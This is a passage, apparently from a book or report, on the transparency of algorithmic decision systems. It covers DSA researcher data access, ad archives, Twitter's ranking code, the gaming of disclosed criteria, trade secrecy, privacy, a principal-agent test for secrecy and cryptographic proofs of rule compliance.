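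Independent researchers need legal protection because companies can forbid the methods they use. Testing a job website for discrimination may require fictitious applicants, which the site's terms usually prohibit. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that researchers who broke such terms for this purpose would not commit a crime under the main US anti-hacking law. A company can still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract. A statute could protect researchers who test in good faith, avoid collecting other people's personal data and give the company time to fix serious security faults before they publish.

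Wright and colleagues raise the possibility of a safe harbour for employers too, so that publishing an honest audit would not expose them to lawsuits. Complete immunity would take evidence away from the people the software had harmed. A better compromise would protect employers only from extra penalties, provided they published the result promptly and corrected the tool by a fixed date.

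## Data access and public reporting by online platforms

A yearly audit can suit a hiring tool, which makes a limited number of decisions about people who have applied, but a social network's ranking system makes billions of small decisions a day, and engineers change it constantly. Suppose an app has 100 million users who each see 200 posts a day, and a change to its ranking raises the share of posts promoting extreme dieting from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. No single user would notice, but the change would add 20 million views of such posts every day. An explanation of why one person saw one post would not reveal the increase, and a report published the following year would come too late for many of the people affected.

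Moderation has the same problem of scale. A system that reviews 10 million posts a day with 99% accuracy still makes 100,000 mistakes. To study such effects, outsiders need current data on many users at once. Platforms used to provide some of this data voluntarily. But Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, a year later, according to Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026).

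The EU's Digital Services Act made data access a legal duty, mainly for the largest platforms and search engines. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to this group (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The table shows how the act's main instruments apply to the dieting example.

| Instrument | What it yields | What it would show about the dieting posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking parameters (Article 27) | The main criteria, in the terms and conditions | That viewing time counts, but not what it leads to |
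| Statements of reasons (Articles 17 and 24) | A record of each restriction | How many posts the app restricted, but not how many it missed |
| Advertisement archive (Article 39) | Advertisements, advertisers, targeting and reach | Which diet products companies promoted |
| Public data (Article 40(12)) | Posts and figures that users can see | How widely posts spread, but not the viewers' ages |
| Vetted access (Article 40(4)) | Internal data | What teenagers saw before and after the change |

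Platforms must also publish yearly risk reports and the Article 37 audits. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found these documents so long and legalistic that they built an AI tool to search them.

### Ranking parameters and statements of reasons

Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their recommendations, why, and how users can change them. A platform can comply with a few sentences about viewing time and followed accounts. This helps users who want different recommendations, but it isn't enough information to predict what a million people will see.

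The largest platforms must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EU's data protection authorities, add that platforms should present the options equally and stop collecting data for profiling while a user has the unprofiled feed selected.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act entitles users to a statement of reasons when a platform removes their post, limits its reach or suspends their account. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists the contents of the statement: the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the rule the user broke and the ways to appeal. Online platforms, except small companies, also send a version without personal data to a public database that the Commission opened in September 2023.

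The database does not contain the posts themselves, so a researcher can count how many posts a platform removed as hate speech but cannot check whether any of them was hateful. Platforms separately report the error rates of their automated moderation, which outsiders cannot verify from the database either.

### What researchers found in the database

Three studies of the database's first months show that platforms used it differently. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) analysed 156 million statements from two months. TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. TikTok may have had more harmful content, stricter rules or a different way of counting, but the database cannot show which.

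*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) covered all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. A substantial part of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. For example, X reported to the database that it used no automation in moderation, although its transparency report that autumn described using machine learning to detect violations.

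*Automated Transparency* (2024) examined 131 million statements from November 2023. It found some gains in transparency, but concluded that the database's structure left platforms too much discretion. Platforms based nearly all their decisions on their own terms and conditions rather than the law, and they could choose broad categories such as "scope of platform service", which reveals little about what was wrong with a post.

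The Commission revised the categories in July 2025, which may have reduced some of these faults, but researchers remain critical. *Big data, small answers* (2025) states in its subtitle that the database "falls short of its regulatory objectives", and *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to link the database's categories to the more specific rules in platforms' terms. A better remedy would be to let vetted researchers inspect a random sample of the restricted posts along with the statements, so that they could estimate how often each platform misapplied its own rules.

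### Advertisement archives

Article 39 requires the largest platforms to keep a searchable public archive of every advertisement for as long as they show it and for a year afterwards. Each entry must include the advertisement itself, on whose behalf it was shown, who paid, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached in each EU country. It need not include the price. A journalist could learn that a diet company aimed an advertisement at young women and reached 40,000 of them in Spain, but not how much the company spent.

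Companies have resisted publication. Amazon won a court order delaying its advertisement archive, but the Court of Justice overturned the order. Peers reports that pornography sites failed to obtain similar delays. TikTok settled by committing to show advertisements in full, with their links and targeting criteria, and to update its archive within 24 hours. The Commission made these commitments binding in December 2025.

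On the same day, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the act. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* lists three breaches: misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertisement archive and obstacles to research. The archive was slow to return results and omitted both the content of advertisements and the legal entity that paid for them, information needed to trace a fraudulent advertiser.

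### Access to public data

Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is publicly accessible on its service. They need not belong to a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, children or fundamental rights. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), applicants have reported unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months, and platforms have rejected projects that were not exclusively about such risks in the EU.

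The decision against X, which attributed €40 million of the fine to researcher access, limits how platforms can restrict that access. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains that a platform may not use prices to restrict research, reject people because of their affiliation or location, or use its terms to forbid scraping (the automated collection of data from web pages).

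X has challenged the fine in the EU's General Court, but it also submitted a plan to comply, promising free access, faster reviews and a better advertisement archive. The board of national regulators found the plan insufficient, partly because of its audit measures. The European Commission accepted it in July 2026 after clarifying what X had to do, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

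Access does not guarantee useful data. Luka Bekavac and Alice Palmieri describe a test of this in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (2026). During the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, researchers used fictitious accounts to record everything that Instagram's and TikTok's recommendation feeds sent to users' devices. They then requested the same posts through the platforms' official research tools.

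| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Instagram posts shown to users but excluded by the follower threshold | 49.35% |
| TikTok posts that became unavailable within weeks | 17.7–23.3% |
| Data fields per post, Instagram | 100 of the 236 sent to a browser |
| Data fields per post, TikTok | 32 of the 186 sent to a browser |

Political posts on TikTok were missing about twice as often as other posts, so the losses were not random. Some of the missing posts had reached millions of views. The missing fields included moderation labels and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach. A study based only on the official data could therefore find little harmful content on a platform because the platform had already deleted it. The fictitious accounts did not represent users as a whole, but they showed that the tools left out much of what people saw.

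Bekavac and Palmieri want X's auditor to run the same kind of comparison, because an auditor who checks only whether X has an application form and a fee waiver would miss all these gaps. They are right. The comparison also shows why the ban on scraping mattered, since nobody could have measured what the official tools omitted without independently collected data.

### From application to secure access

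Public data cannot show what teenagers in particular saw, or what the company's own tests found before it changed the ranking. For that, researchers need vetted access to internal data, which has been open to applications since 29 October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The researcher consults the platform's catalogue of data and applies through an EU portal. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding and explain why they need the data and how they will protect it.
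2. The regulator in the researcher's country may make a first assessment, but the regulator in the platform's country decides. For Meta, TikTok and X, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
3. Within 80 working days, that regulator either sends the platform a formal request, with a deadline and conditions of access, or tells the researcher why it will not. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only if it lacks the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and it must propose an alternative. The regulator has 15 days to respond.
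5. A platform that still disagrees can propose mediation at its own expense, but the regulator may decline.
6. The platform transfers the data or opens a secure environment, where researchers can analyse the data without copying it and the operator logs what they do. It must also supply documentation, such as codebooks.
7. The researchers publish their results free of charge.

The process would take nearly eight months if everyone used the full time allowed, including 65 working days for requesting, arranging and completing mediation. Researchers could still study the dieting posts, since they can ask for past data, but the platform would probably have changed its ranking several more times before they had results.

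The regulation gives a generous range of examples of available data, including what individual users saw, how the platform personalised it, records of changes to moderation systems and the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions on different users. But *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that researchers must specify the data they need before they have seen what exists. The catalogues should help, although platforms write them and do not have to list everything.

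The procedure has produced few results so far. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The first findings of 2026 therefore concerned the quality of public data, not how platforms work internally.

Under Article 40, regulators can demand data themselves and make a platform explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Commission opened in Seville in 2023, gives them technical help, and its scientists analyse ranking and moderation systems for investigations. The centre's *FAQs* (2025) explain both kinds of access to researchers.

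### What released ranking code shows

In March 2023 Twitter published much of the code behind its recommendations, which no law required. The code was unusually informative because Twitter also published the numbers it used to combine predictions about a user's reaction to a post. In part, the formula was:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 13.5 × P(reply) − 369 × P(report)

P is the probability that the user will react in that way. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185. Post B has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.415 and ranks higher. If the system also predicts a 0.1% chance that the user will report B, B's score falls to 0.046, below A's.

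The release showed readers that Twitter valued replies far more than likes. They could not calculate a real post's score, because the probabilities came from a trained model whose internal weights Twitter did not release, and the model used data on users that Twitter could not publish. Readers also could not tell how long the published numbers stayed the same, since Twitter adjusted them periodically. Much of the code for safety and moderation was also left out.

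Even so, the code prompted new questions when readers found labels in it that marked whether an author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter's engineers said they had used the labels only to measure the effects of changes, and they removed them. Readers could not tell from the code whether that account was true.

A month before the release, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what several hundred users saw in Twitter's ranked feed with what they would have seen in chronological order. The ranked feed contained more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other side. The formula makes this plausible, because angry posts may attract replies, but only data from real feeds could establish it.

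In January 2026, X published code for a new system built around a model derived from xAI's Grok. This release left out the numbers used to combine the predictions, so readers could not repeat the calculation above. As ranking comes to depend more on trained models and less on written rules, code alone will reveal less. Vetted researchers could fill part of the gap by requesting A/B test results and the dates of changes to the live settings.

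### Privacy, cost, free speech and political pressure

Researchers have misused platform data. A Cambridge academic's personality quiz collected information on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken it, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data. Secure environments protect internal data well against this risk because researchers cannot take the records away.

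Public data is harder to protect once someone has copied it. Platforms can reasonably argue that a person with 50 followers did not expect to become part of a study. But X sold similar data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, and Bekavac and Palmieri think this defeats its claim that researchers could not have it. They would count everything a platform actively recommends as public. A threshold based on views would be a fair compromise. It would include a small account's post that the platform had shown to a million people and exclude one that only 40 friends had seen.

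Access also costs money. Platforms must build tools and review applications. According to Mondaq, the Irish regulator must judge whether research concerns systemic risks, apply copyright and data protection law, and keep supervising researchers after granting them access. The burden on platforms is modest, since they already hold the data and the heaviest duties apply only to the largest. The regulator's burden is more worrying because a shortage of staff in Dublin could delay research across the EU.

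In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and misinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the requirement probably violated the Constitution because it made companies express opinions on controversial subjects. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

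Defenders of disclosure rely on *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed states to require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services, unless the duty is unjustified or too burdensome. Under this test, a requirement to count removed posts should be safer than a requirement to define hate speech. A duty to explain each removal, like the one in Article 17, is less certain to survive. An appeals court held in 2022 that Florida's version was probably too burdensome, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2024 for other reasons. An American version of Article 40 would have an advantage because it would require platforms to hand over records rather than justify their editorial choices. Requirements to archive advertisements also carry some legal risk. In 2019 another appeals court blocked Maryland from applying its archive rules for political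 advertisements to newspapers' websites.

The law professor Eric Goldman argues that officials can use disclosure rules to punish platforms for editorial choices they dislike. To investigate whether a moderation report is accurate, officials must second-guess the moderation itself, and a company might change its policy to avoid an investigation. The EU act reduces this danger by letting regulators use the data they demand only to check compliance, and by having vetted researchers publish their findings. The breaches in the X case concerned checkmarks, advertisements and data access, not which opinions X allowed.

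The American government nevertheless treats the act as a threat to free speech. In December 2025 it barred five Europeans from entering the country, including leaders of groups that study online hate and disinformation. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the Justice Department asked in September 2026 to support X's court challenge, and that the Commission replied that it was ready to defend its decision. The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade with Washington, so it has reasons unrelated to the evidence to be lenient or severe towards an American platform. An independent agency would be better placed to decide such cases.

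## Gaming, trade secrets and other reasons for secrecy

Organisations that refuse to disclose how a system works usually argue that disclosure would let people game it, let competitors copy it, leak personal data, or help attackers exploit it. Each reason is sound in some cases, but organisations can also use it to hide a bad system, so regulators and courts need a way to tell good claims from bad ones.

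### When disclosure lets people game a system

Gaming means changing a feature that a system measures to get a better result, without changing the quality that the feature stands for. A person will change a measured feature when the benefit outweighs the effort and expense. This does harm only if the underlying quality does not change too.

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them from qualified people. A secret filter accepts only CVs that contain the phrase "stock control". The employer then publishes the rule, and half of the applicants whose CVs lacked the phrase add it.

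| | Qualified applicants accepted | Unqualified applicants accepted | Share of those accepted who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret rule | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 67% |
| Published rule | 180 of 200 | 440 of 800 | 29% |

The secret filter rejected 40 qualified and 720 unqualified applicants. Publishing it lets in half of each group, 20 qualified and 360 unqualified, so the employer has 620 people to interview instead of 240, and most of them can't do the job.

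The result would be different if the employer required a forklift licence. Rejected applicants could meet that requirement only by learning to drive a forklift and passing a test. Publishing the requirement would increase the number of qualified applicants, provided the employer checked that the licences were real.

Publishing the keyword still helped 20 people whom the filter had misjudged. In *The right to game AI-systems*, Van den Boom makes a deliberately speculative proposal to treat gaming as a legitimate way to contest decisions in insurance, health and welfare. The proposal is persuasive for people who are correcting a system's mistake, but in this example 18 unqualified applicants benefit for every qualified one, and they compete with qualified people for the same interviews.

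Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argued that blanket warnings about gaming are exaggerated. In their 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg list four conditions that must all hold before a disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming:

- the system relies on a loose substitute for what the organisation really wants to know
- people can change the feature that the organisation discloses
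- the change is worth its cost to them
- the change does not make them any more deserving of the result

Talbert writes in The Regulatory Review that showing people the decision criteria is risky under three conditions: they have strong incentives to improve their results, they have the technical ability to work out how inputs affect decisions, and what the algorithm measures differs from what it should achieve. Talbert's examples are credit scores and search rankings, both of which gave rise to industries that raise scores or rankings without improving the borrower or the web page.

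Talbert's conditions help identify risky systems, but Cofone and Strandburg's are better for deciding what to publish because they apply to individual features. A credit model might meet all three of Talbert's conditions, yet the lender could safely reveal that the model uses age, because applicants can't change their age.

Gaming can be extensive when the conditions hold. In the 1990s Colombia began giving families a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on interviews at home. Urban families with 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people. After municipal officials learned the formula in 1997, scores clustered at 47, and the number of scores dropped sharply just above it. Separate household surveys, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, showed no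 such drop.

Camacho and Conover also looked for places where unusually many families gave almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% scored below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, which suggests that people falsified the answers rather than the scores.

Local politicians seem to have done much of this gaming, since the drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer. It was smaller where more people read newspapers and belonged to community organisations. The Colombian case is good evidence that gaming happens, but it gives little support for confining disclosure to officials, because the government had given the formula to officials and public scrutiny may have limited the abuse.

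### When openness makes decisions more accurate

Researchers in strategic classification study how to design a system for people who will adapt to it. In the standard model, a person with features x chooses the new features x′ that maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected person will make any change that secures acceptance for less than 2. A designer who knows these costs can allow for them. If anyone can cheaply add 10 points to a score, for example, the designer can raise the pass mark by 10.

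This correction works only if qualified people also know how to add the 10 points. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when a firm keeps such a corrected system secret, so that applicants have to guess the rule from other people's results. It defines the "price of opacity" as the firm's error rate when people guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it.

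They also prove a condition under which secrecy must reduce accuracy. Suppose the system would misjudge 4% of people if everyone knew the rule. When the rule is secret, some people adapt wrongly, and the system rejects them when it would otherwise have accepted them. Some of these rejections may correct mistakes, but for no more than 4% of the population, since only 4% would have been misjudged under a public rule. If secrecy changes the result for more than 8% of the population, more than 4% must be new mistakes, so secrecy creates more mistakes than it removes.

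Ghalme and colleagues then simulated applicants' behaviour with 20,222 records from Prosper, an American lending website. When applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, secrecy reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Even when they had seen 4,096, it reduced accuracy by about 4 points. People with few connections did worst. One simulated user would have been approved without changing her details, but most of the people she could learn from had been refused. She drew the wrong conclusion, changed her details and was refused.

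These results apply to firms that expect people to adapt. The price of opacity can also be negative, as when an employer does better by keeping secret a keyword that nobody can guess. But rules are hard to keep secret for long. Ghalme and colleagues mention a campaign in Germany that collected credit reports from volunteers to reconstruct SCHUFA's scoring formula.

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested the effect of disclosure on 1,557 Kenyans. They gave participants an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as some lenders do to score borrowers. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for instance, high earners. Telling them how the models worked reduced the performance of standard models by 23% on average.

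The researchers had also paid participants to change particular habits, to measure how hard each change was. Sending more texts was easy, while getting other people to call was harder. A model that took this difficulty into account lost only about 8% of its performance after disclosure. A real loan would be worth more than the experiment's rewards, so borrowers might try harder than the participants did. Still, the experiment suggests that much of the damage comes from publishing a model whose designers assumed it would stay secret.

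Openness can also change what applicants invest in. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that hires partly on training, which makes people better at the job, and partly on a feature that is merely more common among good candidates. Carnegie Mellon University's *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses glasses as an example of such a feature. If the firm reveals that glasses count, everyone wears them and they stop being informative. Good candidates must then take the training to stand out, which benefits the firm but may leave the candidates worse off.

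Later theoretical work mostly supports some openness. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that a decision-maker that chooses partly at random can do better by revealing the random choices, because its interests and the applicants' partly align. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that when applicants can see only past versions of a rule, hiding the current one raises the limit on how many mistakes the decision-maker could make. Such limits describe the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

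Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, examine partial disclosure. For example, an employer might announce that an interview will test one of two skills without saying which. Candidates who want to be sure of passing must prepare for both, which gives an advantage to those who already have both. In their model, a regulator limits how vague the organisation may be, and moderate vagueness often produces the most accurate results. For any given system, though, more vagueness can only increase the effort qualified people need to make sure they pass. Hikri and Rosenfeld also assume that everyone prepares for the worst case, but some real candidates would gamble on one skill.

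### Trade secrets

The argument for trade secrecy is that companies won't pay to develop better models if rivals can copy them for free. It is strongest for a product with many buyers, such as a commercial credit score. Cofone and Strandburg consider it much weaker for government systems. If public employees built the tool, taxpayers have already paid for it, and if a company built it under contract for the government, the contract price can cover the cost of development.

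Trade secrecy is normally limited because competitors may take a product apart or invent the same thing independently. These possibilities hardly limit secrecy for decision systems. A rival can't buy and dismantle a bank's scoring model as it could a machine, nor can it buy the years of payment records used to train the model. The bank may have collected those records cheaply through its ordinary business, so secrecy can protect it for far longer than its investment justifies.

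Secrecy can also help worse products sell. A landlord who buys a tenant-screening tool never learns how the rejected applicants would have behaved, so he or she can't tell whether the tool is good. If its error rates are also secret, the developer may earn more by advertising the tool than by making it more accurate.

The conflict is sharpest in criminal trials. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets from defendants. A judge can issue a protective order, which lets the defence examine the material but not share it. Wexler doubts that disclosure on these terms would harm innovation much. If a defence expert works for a competitor, the judge can exclude that expert and choose another.

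American courts have disagreed about whether defendants can see the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. A California appeals court refused a murder defendant access in 2015. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered access under a protective order. The New Jersey court had the better approach, since a jury can't weigh the evidence properly if the defence hasn't been able to look for faults in the code.

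Some claims to secrecy are plainly exaggerated. Cofone and Strandburg report that New York City school officials cited both trade secrets and gaming to justify keeping parents from seeing how the admissions lottery worked, even though it depends partly on random numbers. The city's public DNA laboratory also resisted releasing its program's code. After a federal judge ordered access in 2016, a defence expert found that the program discarded some data without telling its users. According to NYU Law's *Inner Workings*, Strandburg began this research because she and Cofone suspected that "sometimes this gaming argument was being used as an excuse". These cases don't show how often organisations exaggerate the need for secrecy.

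European law already rejects the broadest claims to trade secrecy. Antunes (2025) writes in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* that, after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, trade secrets do not give companies a veto over access.

### Personal data and security

Publishing training data can expose the people in it, even if their names are removed. Someone who knows a neighbour's age, postcode and date of admission might find that neighbour in a hospital's records. Releasing only the model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In a "membership inference" attack, an outsider uses a model's answers to guess whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Large language models can also sometimes repeat passages they were trained on.

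Organisations can usually describe their data instead of releasing it, by publishing its sources, its dates and the share of each group in it. If these figures could identify someone, the organisation can use differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise to published statistics. At a common setting, adding or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most about 10%.

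The noise matters most for small groups. At that setting, it typically changes a count by about 14 people. This hardly affects the figure of 4,000 claimants wrongly suspended in the invented welfare example, but it would make a count of 20 nearly useless. A regulator should therefore see exact figures for small groups in confidence, even when the public can't.

Security is a good reason to withhold some details. A bank that published every signal its fraud detection system uses would help thieves avoid detection, and a language model's weights can't be recalled once someone has copied them. But engineers have long distrusted systems that are safe only while their design stays secret, because designs leak. Encryption is secure even when everyone knows the method, because only the key has to stay secret, and its owner can replace it.

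A fraud detection model has no such key, but random checks can serve a similar purpose. A welfare office could announce that it reviews 1% of claims at random in addition to those its model selects. A dishonest claimant who knew every rule still couldn't be certain of avoiding review.

### The principal-agent test

Organisations may be honest or self-serving when they ask for secrecy, so Cofone and Strandburg propose a test that doesn't depend on trusting them. Their test treats the public as the principal and the organisation as its agent. The organisation's interests can differ from the public's when it designs a system, because it may save money by tolerating mistakes that harm other people. They can also differ when it decides what to disclose, because secrecy hides those savings.

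The test starts with how often each kind of mistake occurs and how mistakes and outcomes are spread across groups, which is information that would help neither cheats nor competitors. Here, a "false negative" is a wrongly unfavourable decision, such as refusing a good borrower, and a "false positive" is a wrongly favourable one. The pattern of mistakes and outcomes determines how sceptical a regulator or court should be.

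| Pattern of mistakes | Likely explanation | Strength of the case for secrecy | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few of either kind, in every group | Careful design | Gaming seldom possible; trade secrets matter most here | Usually full disclosure of non-commercial systems, tailored disclosure of commercial ones |
| Many of both kinds | Neglect, unless a rough sort is enough | Very weak | Extensive disclosure |
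| A moderate number, evenly spread | A reasonable compromise, or too little effort | Sometimes good | Publish what people can't game and show the rest to an overseer |
| A moderate number, mostly of one kind | A justified choice, or self-interest | Depends on which mistakes society minds more | The organisation must justify the imbalance or disclose more |
| A moderate number, unequal between groups | Bias or neglect | Weak | A presumption of further disclosure, which the organisation can rebut |

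Accurate systems are seldom easy to game, because what they measure is usually tied to the quality they are meant to detect. One exception would be a house that only gang members visit. The police can accurately identify gang members by their visits, but the gang can move once it knows that the police are watching. An organisation that relies on such an exception has to explain it.

The test also includes checking for inconsistency. If a benefits agency already pays many people who don't qualify and seems untroubled by it, its sudden fear that disclosure would add a few more is suspicious.

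COMPAS, the tool used in the Loomis case, fits the last row of the table. ProPublica's 2016 analysis of defendants in Florida found that COMPAS was about equally accurate overall for Black and white defendants but made different mistakes. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, it had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Under the test, Northpointe would have to justify this difference or disclose more. Gaming would be a poor reason for secrecy, because nobody can change a criminal record. But Northpointe sells COMPAS, so disclosure to defence experts might be fairer than publication.

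Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Two research teams showed in 2016 that if one group reoffends more often, a tool generally can't equalise both this chance and the share of non-reoffenders who are wrongly flagged. For example, suppose two groups each have 100 people, of whom 50 in the first and 25 in the second will reoffend. If the tool identifies 60% of future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend, it must flag 50 people in the first group and 25 in the second. It flags 20 and 10 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 50 people in the first group who would not have reoffended, but only 13% of the 75 in the second.

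Unequal mistakes can therefore arise without neglect, and the presumption will apply to many systems whose developers have nothing to hide. This is tolerable because the penalty is only a duty to explain. Northpointe, for example, would have had to present its defence along with the evidence.

PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would occur, made far more mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg cite an investigation in which 99.4% to 99.9% of its predictions were wrong, depending on the crime. They blame police incentives, because officers complain when the program misses a crime but not when it sends them to the wrong place. The test would call for extensive disclosure.

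That is probably right, but the error rate alone doesn't prove that PredPol was useless. Crime at a given place and time is so rare that almost any prediction of it will fail. If random patrols found a crime 0.05% of the time and the program succeeded 0.5% of the time, the program would be ten times better and still wrong 99.5% of the time. The test should therefore require a comparison with what the organisation would otherwise do.

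Cofone and Strandburg's proposal has other weaknesses. It leaves the boundaries between few, moderate and many mistakes to political judgement. The organisation also calculates its own error rates, so it can choose test cases or a definition of a correct decision that favour it. Cofone and Strandburg respond that an organisation unable to produce any figures has already given a reason for concern. But to calculate its error rate, even an honest lender would have to estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid, or approve some of them as an experiment.

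They also reason that when mistakes are evenly balanced, there is no general reason to expect more gaming than correction of errors, but they overlook how many qualified and unqualified people are rejected. Suppose the employer's filter misjudged 15% of qualified and 15% of unqualified applicants. It would reject 30 qualified people and 680 unqualified ones. If half of each group added the keyword, 15 people would correct a mistake and 340 would game the filter. An error profile therefore needs to include the number of people rejected in each group as well as the error rates.

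### Giving different people different access

If the test leads to more disclosure, the organisation need not disclose everything to everyone. Cofone and Strandburg suggest several levels of detail, ranging from a general description, to facts about the data, to code with sensitive parts removed. A general description may be too vague to reveal bias, so they favour releasing information in phases, with each unsatisfactory answer leading to a demand for more detail.

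For the most sensitive material, Talbert points to the US Census Bureau's research data centres, which give approved researchers secure access to confidential records, as the Digital Services Act does to platform data. This arrangement could let researchers test a fraud model without helping anyone evade it. Its weakness is that readers can't repeat the analysis, so another approved team should be able to.

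Courts can restrict access in two ways. Under a protective order, each side's lawyers and experts can see the material and argue about it. In a closed (in camera) review, only the judge sees it. Closed review protects secrets better, but few judges could have found the fault in New York's DNA program on their own. Closed review is suited to deciding whether something is really a trade secret, but disputes about whether a program works need an expert on each side.

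### Proving that a rule was followed

Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), proposed using two cryptographic tools to check some decisions without revealing the rule. The first is a commitment. The organisation combines its rule with a long random number and publishes a short code computed from the two. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the organisation can't later substitute a different rule that matches it. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

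The credit agency with the invented scorecard could use them as follows:

1. It publishes a commitment to its scoring formula before it takes applications.
2. It tells the applicant which data it used and that she scored 56.
3. It sends her a proof that the committed formula turns those data into 56.
4. Her software checks the proof without learning the formula.
5. If a dispute arises, a court can make the agency open the commitment and show the formula to an expert.

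| Question | Does the proof answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the agency use the formula it had fixed in advance? | Yes |
| Did it use the same formula for everyone? | Yes, if every applicant gets a proof tied to the same commitment |
| Does the formula ignore birthplace? | Only if the agency proves this separately, and another factor could still stand in for birthplace |
| Were the applicant's data correct? | No, but she can check them herself |
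| Is the formula accurate, fair or lawful? | No |
| Why was she refused? | No |

Such a proof would have met part of the Houston teachers' complaint. The district could have shown a teacher that the secret program produced her score from the recorded data, without revealing her colleagues' results. The proof would not have shown that the program measured good teaching. It also would not have revealed a programming error already in the committed formula, because every proof would still have been valid.

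Researchers later extended these methods to machine learning. In 2023 Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues published a way to prove that a company trained a decision tree within a stated fairness limit, without revealing the tree or the data. The company still chooses the data, so the proof does little to show that the tree will be fair to people unlike those in the data. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that they could prove in under 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given output. That would be fast enough for checking a disputed benefit decision, but not for checking every post on a social network.

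Lotteries are the best use for these proofs, because a lottery is fair if the organiser follows the procedure. Kroll and colleagues discuss the American lottery for immigrant visas, and the New York school lottery could use the same method. The city would commit to a secret number before applications closed and combine it with a number drawn in public afterwards. Neither officials nor parents could manipulate the result, and each family could check its own place in the draw.
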